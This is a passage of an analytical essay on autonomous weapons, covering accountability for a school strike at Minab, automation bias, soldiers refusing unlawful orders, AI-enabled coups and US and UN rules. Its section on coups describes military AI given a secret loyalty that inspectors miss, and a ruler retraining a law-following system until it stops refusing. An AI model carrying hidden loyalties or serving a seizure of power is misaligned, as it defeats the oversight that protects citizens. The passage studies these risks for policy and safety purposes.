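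The ignored warnings could make a criminal charge more likely. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that reckless attacks on civilians can be war crimes, although many lawyers read the Rome Statute more narrowly. An officer who approved the strike after seeing that the building's record was years old, and understanding that civilians might now be inside, would have a much weaker defence than one who saw a record with no warnings.

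The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish, and prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own order was criminal.

Suppliers are even less likely to be convicted. A company that sells a general tool for planning attacks doesn't normally do so for the purpose of helping to bomb schools. American civil law also protects many military contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded companies whose equipment meets a government-approved design, provided they have warned the government of the dangers they know about. This gives a developer a reason to tell the Pentagon about a dangerous feature, but little reason to remove it unless the Pentagon asks.

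The state is the easiest to hold responsible in principle, because it answers for the acts of its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to its embassy in Belgrade and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. In 1996 it agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner. The UN mission has also called for reparations based on its findings, but a government that hasn't accepted blame is unlikely to pay soon.

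### If a learned policy had picked the school

At Minab, investigators can look for a person behind each failure. If a network trained like the TigerClaw commander had chosen the building because attacking buildings beside naval bases had earned it points in simulation, the choice would be harder to trace to a person. No one would have written a rule for attacking schools or proposed this one as a target, and the policy that chose it would consist of millions of numbers.

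The philosopher Andreas Matthias foresaw this difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for a machine when they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so Matthias argues that blaming them would be unjust. Society then has to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

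Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could make bad choices, and they don't control what it learned. The commander ordered the mission but didn't order the killing of surrendering soldiers. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, whom nobody fully controls but who is too immature to take the blame. He thinks a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each wrongful death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

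One reply is that commanders answer for what they deploy. Sparrow considers it and objects that the more independently a weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it. But a commander who can't predict a single choice may still know roughly how often the weapon goes wrong. Suppose that tests show one wrongful attack in 200. The chance of at least one in 1,000 attacks is

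1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and the average is five. A commander who launches all 1,000 has knowingly accepted about five wrongful attacks, and it seems fair to demand a justification for that. This is a good answer to Matthias and Sparrow about moral responsibility, at least when the tests resemble the battlefield. When they don't, the commander can answer for using a weapon without knowing its error rate.

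Criminal law is less suited to this case because courts usually judge attacks one at a time, and for each attack the commander could truthfully say that a wrongful death was unlikely. A legislature could close this gap by making it an offence to deploy such a weapon without adequate testing, or outside the conditions in which it passed its tests.

The second reply is that the state can pay the victims even when no individual is guilty. This would give families something that a search for a culprit might not. But it does little to deter an officer who pays nothing personally. A state can also easily withhold even an admission, as the months of silence since Minab show.

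Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that human wars have such gaps too. Nobody went to prison for the Belgrade or Kunduz strikes. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller go further in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), arguing that the important question is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design so that it does. We accept that a well-built bridge may occasionally fail without anyone being to blame, and we might accept the same of a weapon that met a strict enough standard.

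The comparison with bridges is weaker for people who never agreed to live near the weapon and get no benefit from it. The record of impunity undermines the claim that autonomy would create an entirely new moral problem, but an army that already struggles to hold people to account also has less excuse for adding a machine that makes it harder. The public does not know who was responsible for Minab mainly because the inquiry has been secret. A learned policy would add another difficulty, because even investigators with every document might find no decision to attack the school.

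### When approval is a real judgement

The US military said in March that humans "always make final decisions" about what to shoot, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. This is reassuring only if the humans sometimes reject the machine's advice. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, since the 1990s.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97% of them. Those with the aid followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted the advice. Experienced professionals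 make such errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that airline pilots missed about 55% of the problems that their automation failed to flag. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) combined studies of computer advice in medicine and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving their own answer, some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their minds. The researchers described some of these sources as more thoroughly tested than others. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off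 among people who knew the most.

Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew about AI and didn't train anyone, so their result doesn't show that a short course in AI makes officers worse at this. Their participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake. Still, the result is a reason to worry about people who have learned just enough to feel confident, so an army should test its officers before and after such a course.

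Automation bias may not explain the Minab strike. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. If so, the reviewers trusted a bad record, and telling them to be more sceptical of the software would have done little good, because they needed information from outside the database that held the record.

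Suppose again that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A reviewer who checks each target against fresh images and catches nine in ten errors would let one through. If he only rereads the faulty records the software used, he would let through all ten, however conscientious he is, and the army could still say that a human had approved every strike.

The fresh check is feasible. If it takes two hours per target, 1,000 targets require 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. An operator with a drone swarm may have only seconds to decide on each attack, but a school doesn't move, and American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for years. They could have spread the checks over the weeks before the war. The hundreds of late additions to the target lists that Newswav describes would have made this harder, though an army can also postpone strikes on targets it hasn't checked.

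Maven could enforce the check by refusing to release any target whose images nobody had reviewed within, say, a year, rather than showing a warning that a busy officer can dismiss. The masks that kept the German army's agent on its assigned road worked in a similar way. Some legitimate targets would have to wait, and a commander might need a way to override the lock in an emergency. The override should require a name and a reason, which would also give investigators a starting point. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

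An army could test whether its officers are exercising judgement by planting errors. Suppose it mixed 20 old, mislabelled records of schools and clinics into an exercise with 1,000 targets. Stopping 18 of them would suggest that the officers were checking the targets, while stopping only two would show the army, before a war, that they were approving targets with little scrutiny. The exercise would also have to reproduce the hours, the pressure from above and the likely damage to an officer's career from slowing everything down. The commanders in Florida who refused to attack the white pickup trucks passed a small test of this kind, though without a war going on around them.

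Without such evidence, a human approver may mostly serve to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in an article of that name (2019), because the person closest to a failure absorbs the damage and protects the rest of the system, like the front of a car in a crash. Punishing only the officer who approved the Minab strike would fit this description if the officer had seen only a database record with no sign of a problem. It would let off whoever left the database uncorrected and whoever decided there was no time to re-verify it.

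Lewis considers the check after an attack more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school in Minab (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The campaign continued, and within a month it had struck 13,000 targets. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether anyone rechecked the other old records before the strikes continued.

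## Soldiers who refuse orders: conscience as a check on abuse

In StarCraft, units attack whatever the player tells them to, but real soldiers sometimes refuse orders. On a few occasions, their refusal has helped to stop a massacre or defeat a coup. Opponents of autonomous weapons worry that armies would lose this check if they replaced soldiers with machines. How much they would lose depends on how often soldiers refuse, why they refuse, and whether their refusal makes any difference.

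### The march in Leipzig

In the autumn of 1989, East Germans were demonstrating against their communist government every Monday in Leipzig. On 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, ordered regional party chiefs to prevent any further unrest. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle writes in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* that a force of about 8,000, including police, secret police, soldiers and workers' militia, assembled for the next day's march. Their orders were to keep a march from forming or, if that failed, to break it up, surround the separated groups and arrest the leaders. *9 October in Leipzig* reports that people in the city heard rumours of tanks and an order to shoot.

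More than 70,000 people marched anyway. At 6.35 p.m. the local police chief got the interior minister's agreement to protect his own men instead of attacking. The party official in charge, Helmut Hackenberg, then ordered the force to do nothing unless the marchers attacked, which they did not. He had also telephoned Berlin to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station, but the marchers had passed the station by the time he got a call back.

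The best evidence of conscience comes from the militia. Five of its companies turned up with only 40% to 58% of their members, and Hertle writes that half of the fighters had stayed at home or changed sides. Activists had also handed out 30,000 leaflets urging both marchers and security forces to avoid violence, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. But militiamen may have stayed at home because they feared getting hurt or ending up on the losing side. Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the commanders' will to act. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, points to Soviet advice against using force. None of these accounts describes anyone refusing an order to shoot that evening.

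An automated force would have turned up at full strength. Its commanders would also have had less to fear from a large crowd, because none of their own men would have faced it.

### The assault that never came in Moscow

On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB security service, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, led the resistance from a government building called the White House. The coup collapsed within three days, without an assault on the building.

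*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a study from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, finds that the army did not mutiny. Tanks entered Moscow as ordered, and nobody objected when generals and KGB officials met to plan the assault. Only a few troops went over to Yeltsin. The study concludes that the crowds around the building and the danger of major bloodshed or civil war deterred Yazov from ordering the attack. It adds that commanders at all levels were willing to deploy troops but balked at using them against the resistance.

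In Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021), the journalist David Satter gives more credit to a refusal. The KGB's elite Alpha unit was supposed to lead the assault. Its members were sure they could take the building within half an hour, but they feared more deaths than in Tiananmen Square. They also had a grievance from January, when they helped attack the television tower in Vilnius and 14 Lithuanians and one of their own men died. KGB officials concealed the unit's role, and no high-ranking official went to the man's funeral. This time the unit told its commander that it would not take part. Yazov could still have attacked with other troops, but his aides warned of a "sea of blood" and he withdrew the army.

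In the best-documented refusal, the soldiers were horrified at a massacre and also suspected that their superiors would disown the men who carried it out. Their refusal may still have limited the plotters' power, since a refusal has the same effect whatever the motive. But the motives matter to whether soldiers would refuse again, because a ruler can deal with a grievance about funerals more easily than with a moral objection.

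Claims that officers made after the coup had failed deserve less trust. General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroops, said that on the first evening he and his deputies had refused an order to arrest Yeltsin, according to The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011). Yet the next day he helped to plan the assault, and he later testified that he had thought it a "dubious idea" but had not said so. He was also privately promising Yeltsin that he would defy an order to attack, so he was well placed whichever side won.

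Refusal can also fail. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army into Beijing against protesters. The authorities imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose troops killed at least several hundred people around Tiananmen Square in June.

### My Lai and the man with a helicopter

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. *My Lai* (Jones, 2017) reports that the Army's preliminary count was 360, while the memorial at the site lists 504 names. Lieutenant William Calley's platoon herded villagers onto a trail and beside a ditch, and Calley ordered his men to shoot them.

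Some soldiers refused to shoot. Private Paul Meadlo fired about three magazines into the group on the trail, then tried to hand his weapon to Dennis Conti, who told him to let Calley do it. At the ditch, James Dursi, Robert Maples and Ronald Grzesik all refused direct orders. Merle Wilberding, an Army lawyer in Calley's appeal, gives these details in HistoryNet and argues from the trial transcript that most of the platoon's enlisted men refused to take part. He names only five, well short of a platoon, and his reading may fit the shootings at the trail and the ditch better than the whole morning. Jones notes that the Army's own inquiry recommended charges against many soldiers.

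These refusals saved few if any of the villagers, because Calley and others did the shooting instead. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson had more means to intervene, and his refusal stopped the killing. In History News Network's *The Whistleblowers of the My Lai Massacre*, Jones describes how Thompson landed between a squad of soldiers and some villagers running for a bunker. He told his crew, Glenn Andreotta and Larry Colburn, to shoot any American who fired on him or the civilians. He then coaxed nine people out of the bunker and radioed another helicopter to fly them to safety. His report to headquarters led to a ceasefire shortly before noon, which Jones believes saved hundreds of lives.

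Thompson's actions are much clearer evidence of conscience than the events in Leipzig or Moscow, because no crowd threatened him and he had nothing to gain politically. But he also had a helicopter, two machine guns, a radio and his own superiors to report to, while the men at the ditch could only refuse to fire their rifles. An army of machines would have nobody in Thompson's position unless commanders deliberately kept people where they could see what was happening and stop it.

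### Why a ruler needs many people

The political argument against autonomous weapons starts from the ruler's side:

1. To control a population by force, a ruler needs thousands of people to carry weapons, guard buildings and drive vehicles.
2. Some of them will refuse, stay at home or warn the victims, and the ruler can't be sure beforehand how many.
3. Machines let fewer people apply the same force, and the ruler can choose those few for their loyalty.
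4. A small group could therefore repress a population, or seize power, when most soldiers would have refused to help.

Suppose a ruler has N soldiers and needs m of them. The operation fails if the share who refuse is greater than

1 − m/N

A ruler who has 8,000 soldiers and needs 5,000 of them to clear a city's streets will fail if more than 37.5% refuse. If 40 operators can do the same work with drones, the ruler will fail only if more than 99.5% refuse. Even in an army that overwhelmingly opposes the order, the ruler may be able to find 40 people who will carry it out.

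Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They describe three dangers. A head of state could openly insist that military AI systems obey one person and not the law. A developer or official could give the systems a secret loyalty that inspectors miss, and that later versions inherit if AI helps to build them. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A coup would not require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

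Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument today. Ukraine's robot assault near Lyptsi involved roughly three people for every drone, and Swarmer's crews still have about one person per drone. A ruler with such equipment would depend on technicians and battery suppliers, who could also refuse. They might be less likely to refuse than soldiers, since someone who charges batteries in a warehouse may never learn what the drones did. Soldiers outside the plot could also jam the drones or shoot them down. But the American and Ukrainian programmes are trying to let each person direct more drones, and each success makes step 3 more realistic. To judge the danger, one would have to count everyone the drones depend on, including the people who repair and load them.

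Soldiers who are free to disobey can also overthrow elected governments, as armies have done many times. Yazov was referring to one of these coups when he said in 1991 that he would not be "a Pinochet", after the general who took power in Chile in 1973. Machines that obeyed only a lawful government would make such coups harder. Automation therefore strengthens whoever controls the machines, and its effect on liberty depends on how well the law constrains that person.

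### Police forces and armed groups

The same reasoning applies to police. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, warned in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that states could use lethal robots to suppress demonstrations, terrorise their populations and fight "wars" on drugs.

In July 2016, police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. In 2018, Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border. San Francisco's city government voted in 2022 to let police kill with robots in emergencies, then reversed itself a week later after a public outcry. These cases show that governments are interested in keeping officers at a distance, but an officer still had to decide on each attack and could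 have declined.

Autonomous police weapons would also have to pick people out of a crowd. Human Rights Watch argues that developers could introduce their biases through the programming or the choice of training data. A biased recognition program could do more widespread harm than a biased officer because it would repeat the same error in every city that bought it.

Armed groups have used cheap drones for about a decade. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Russia's defence ministry said that 13 home-made drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Attacks like these are evidence that armed groups can build or adapt drones and launch several at once, but not that the drones coordinated as a swarm.

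Real swarm software would help such groups much as it would help a ruler. A conspiracy has to recruit people, and every recruit may inform the police or lose heart. At today's ratio of about one crew member per drone, an attack with 100 drones requires about 100 people who can keep a secret. If five people could launch and direct them, the police would have far fewer chances to hear about the plot. But the spread of drones can also weaken a dictator. Syrian rebels used small attack drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

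### Killing without a decision

A separate moral argument would apply even if no ruler abused autonomous weapons and the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged the killing justified. The duty applies in peacetime as well as war, according to *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making*, a summary of the article. Asaro also finds a requirement for human judgement implicit in the laws of war, according to *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, another version of the summary. These laws require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain, and use only the force they need.

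Heyns reached a similar view, writing that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people, as JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) reports. On this view, a machine can calculate but can't understand what a person loses by dying. Heyns was asking for a moratorium, despite the headline. He told the UN Human Rights Council that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

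Artillery is an awkward case for this argument. A gun crew that shells a wood 15 kilometres away can't see the soldiers in it, let alone weigh each life. Heyns (2017) points out that even as weapons' range has grown, the person firing them has generally still decided when to use force and against whom. An artillery crew decides only to fire on whoever is in the wood. If that counts as deciding, an operator who orders drones to attack soldiers in the same wood during the next five minutes seems to have decided too, and the drones might spare a farmer whom the shells would have killed.

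The answer changes if the drones search a whole district for a day, because the operator then has little idea who will die and the machine's classification replaces the operator's decision. The principle therefore seems to depend on how well a person could foresee the victims when giving the order. That is a matter of degree, and a commander who approves 20 attacks after spending six seconds on each may not satisfy the principle either.

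Anti-personnel mines fail the test more clearly than most drones would. The soldier who lays a mine doesn't choose who steps on it, and it can kill a child decades later. Asaro and Heyns could accept this and condemn mines too. Most countries have banned them by treaty, though chiefly because of civilian casualties. But a mine with a sensor that lets children pass would sort people into those it kills and those it spares. Human Rights Watch objects to weapons that reduce people to data points in this way, yet hardly anyone would prefer a mine without the sensor out of respect for the victims' dignity. Saving a child's life seems to matter more than avoiding a machine's judgement when the two conflict.

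Amanda Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist, reasonably concludes from such problems that opponents of autonomous weapons should combine the dignity argument with other objections, because other weapons also offend against dignity and the concept is ambiguous. The philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022) proposes restricting autonomous weapons instead of banning them all. He argues that a machine can respect dignity if it behaves as a responsible soldier would, for instance by minimizing harm to civilians. This addresses the worry about what the machine does, but not Asaro's objection that nobody decided to kill.

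The argument is stronger when applied to policing. An enemy soldier is usually a lawful target because of the army he belongs to, so even human opponents rarely weigh his life individually. But a police officer has to justify lethal force by what the particular person is doing. Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

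### Soldiers also commit atrocities

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that conscience is an unreliable safeguard. Declassified Army files contain more than 300 allegations of murder and assault by American troops in Vietnam, not counting the killings at My Lai. The survey that Arkin cites suggests that many soldiers would not even report a comrade for killing a civilian.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) gives more discouraging evidence. In July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp ordered a German reserve police battalion to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, and allowed men who did not feel up to it to step out. About a dozen of nearly 500 did so. More dropped out once the shooting started, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of the men assigned to shoot continued until the end, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people.

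The ruler's formula explains why such a low rate of refusal made so little difference. If 20% refuse, a commander who needs fewer than 80% of the men can still go ahead. Refusal checks abuse only when an order repels a large share of the force, or when the refuser has unusual power, as Thompson did. It was most effective at protecting crowds of the soldiers' compatriots and did little to protect foreigners or minorities whom the soldiers had learned to despise.

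This is a strong objection to relying on conscience, but it doesn't by itself favour machines. Obedient machines would have killed everyone at Józefów too, without even the few refusals. They would prevent atrocities that soldiers commit against orders, out of rage or cruelty, but make it easier to carry out those that leaders order. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, responds to the hope that calm machines will kill more humanely. It argues that autonomous weapons weaken their users' moral restraint by making killing more routine and making it seem more authorised.

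### Who keeps the records

Machines can also record what they do. Soldiers lied about My Lai for more than a year, and the Army's inquiry found concealment at every level of the division's command, from company up, as Stars and Stripes reports. The division gave Thompson and his crew medals for rescuing children from crossfire with enemy fighters, although no enemy fighters were there. According to History News Network, the citations relied on eyewitness statements with forged signatures. Drone video with a reliable time stamp would have made that story much harder to invent.

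But someone would have had to release the video. The public learned of My Lai because Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about it from others, wrote to 30 political and military leaders, and because an Army photographer handed over his own colour pictures. The government controls the records of the Minab strike and has not published its findings. Automatic logs would be a safeguard if an outside body, such as a court, received a copy that the army could not alter. Otherwise, replacing soldiers would give investigators better evidence but remove the witnesses most likely to prompt an investigation.

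Witnesses can also suffer retaliation for speaking out. Thompson received death threats, and people left mutilated animals on his doorstep. Part of the appeal of designing weapons to refuse orders is that a machine has no career or family to lose.

### A weapon that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge demands them. Otherwise, people in power could surround themselves with "AI henchmen" willing to break any law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without rights, and would require governments in particular to use only agents that follow the law. Arkin's ethical governor applied a similar idea to single attacks, but law-following AI would also have to recognise an unlawful campaign or ruler.

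A simple version would check each order before passing it to the weapon. It would reject an order that was clearly illegal and send a doubtful one to a military lawyer. American military law sets a comparable standard for human soldiers, who should not obey an order that "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would know to be illegal.

A system built to refuse illegal orders would have given different results in the three events at the start of this section. At My Lai, a working system would have refused, because shooting prisoners under guard is plainly illegal. In Leipzig, the march was unlawful under East German rules, as the police chief's report said that night, so a system that followed those rules might have helped the government break it up. In Moscow, the troops' orders came from the real defence minister, and the plotters claimed that the vice-president had lawfully taken over.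 The software would have had to settle a constitutional dispute within hours, while the plotters controlled most of the official information.

Designers could add prohibitions that don't depend on national law, such as a ban on firing into unarmed crowds, which would have applied in Leipzig. The weapon would have to recognise an unarmed crowd, and an enemy could try to exploit the ban by sending fighters in among civilians. The army would object that some refusals are mistakes. If the software wrongly rejected one in 100 lawful orders, it would reject ten in an operation with 1,000, and soldiers might die as a result.

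Unlike 8,000 people with separate consciences, identical copies of a software conscience with the same information will usually all refuse or all obey. If the rule for refusing works, no copy will carry out the ruler's order, which is better protection than the half-empty militia companies in Leipzig. But if a false report about armed rioters deceives one copy, it will probably deceive them all. An army can give the system thousands of unlawful orders in simulation and count the refusals, which it can't do with soldiers. A ruler who wants obedience can run the same test and retrain the system until it stops refusing.

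The value of the whole scheme therefore depends on who can change the software. If a defence minister can install an update alone, the weapon's refusals last only as long as the minister's patience. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems. One way to protect the rules would be for the weapon to accept changes only with the digital signatures of, say, three out of five bodies, such as the legislature, a court, the army's lawyers, the developer and an inspector. If a ruler had a 20% chance of winning over each one, and these chances were independent, the chance of getting at least three would be about 6%:

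10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The protection disappears if the ruler appoints all five. It also fails if people who physically hold the weapons can replace their computers, although the ruler would again need a few willing technicians to do this.

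## Rules on human judgement: the US directive, the Geneva talks and company limits

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its weakness is that the Pentagon wrote it and can rewrite it. Governments are also discussing an international agreement in Geneva, and a few technology companies limit how armies may use their products.

A hypothetical attack makes these limits easier to compare. An operator draws a square on a map, 2 km on each side, approves it for one hour, and launches 12 drones to destroy military vehicles inside it. The drones choose which vehicles to strike. The operator can call them back while the radio works, but doesn't see each target before the strike. A car travelling at 30 km/h crosses the square in four minutes, so all the traffic there at the end of the hour may have been outside the square when the operator approved the attack.

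### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US government called the term flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the 2023 revision kept this phrase and that it has been central to the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the Pentagon for missing a second chance to clarify it.

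The phrase does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise the judgement hours earlier by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. An engineer also cannot tell from the phrase whether a particular design complies.

Other parts of the directive are more precise. The Pentagon must test weapons in realistic conditions, against an adaptive enemy, and look for unanticipated behaviour. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Operators need controls they can readily understand and a clear procedure for switching functions off.

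An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Four kinds of weapon don't need these reviews:

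- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions.
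- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

The rules on testing and human judgement still apply to these weapons.

Whether the 12 drones need senior approval depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. If the operator had selected one column of trucks, the swarm would be semi-autonomous and exempt, even if the drones then divided the trucks among themselves and timed the strikes. In the hypothetical attack, the operator has chosen only a type of target, so the swarm is autonomous. The exemptions for defence don't apply because the drones are attacking.

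The officials could still approve it, but they would have to check that the limits of one hour and 2 km worked and that the design took account of the risk to people and objects that weren't targets. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for the risk of unintended attacks to be "acceptable" while the weapon still does its job. It also leaves the officials to decide whether approving a square on a map is enough human judgement.

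The directive requires engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, but it also requires a new senior review if the weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those already approved. An army that retrains its drones after meeting a new jammer could need two more rounds of approval, or it could decide that the change was not substantial. If it retrained them every week, it would be under a lot of pressure to avoid new reviews by treating the changes as minor.

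The directive therefore sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and doesn't ban any type. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI policy, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, though part of the notice may be classified. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive doesn't bind the CIA or the police.

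The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so a program like Maven can recommend a thousand targets without a review, as long as people order the strikes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. This seems sensible after Minab, because reviewers who examined only the Tomahawk missile would not have learned about the old record in the database.

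### The order to rewrite it

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and requires a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, controllable and respectful of the chain of command, and it keeps commanders accountable. It doesn't mention the directive's phrase about human judgement.

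The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* noted in early September that the deadline fell that week. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version since then, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rule. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to start the Autonomous Warfare Command (a plan reported by Vincent) to speed up the purchase of autonomous weapons.

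A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, in the hope that the country where it happened would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

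Other Democrats in Congress feared that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In the summer, a Senate panel approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be a stronger safeguard than the directive, because the defense secretary couldn't change it alone.

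### Geneva agrees to write something

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up the text. The governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

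Other accounts of the same night are gloomier. The Guardian described a collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Most governments had wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but an all-night session, which ended just before five in the morning, gave the experts a much weaker task, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no obligations. The title of Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), a post on a Lausanne law professor's site, is a fair middle description. The experts' previous task, from 2023, was to work out elements of an agreement. They must now write one, but governments still haven't settled what kind of document it will be.

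The Science Diplomat reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules, and both governments have long argued that the existing law of war covers these weapons. The Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both countries. Either country could have blocked an agreement alone, because all 128 parties to the convention must agree.

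The same rule will apply to the finished text. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate one within a year. Under the convention, however, supporters cannot outvote Russia. The Guardian reported that the convention's parties had adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although they did agree in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions.

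The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The mine ban has made these weapons disreputable in much of the world, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers might have the same weaknesses, though it could still influence what their allies are willing to buy.

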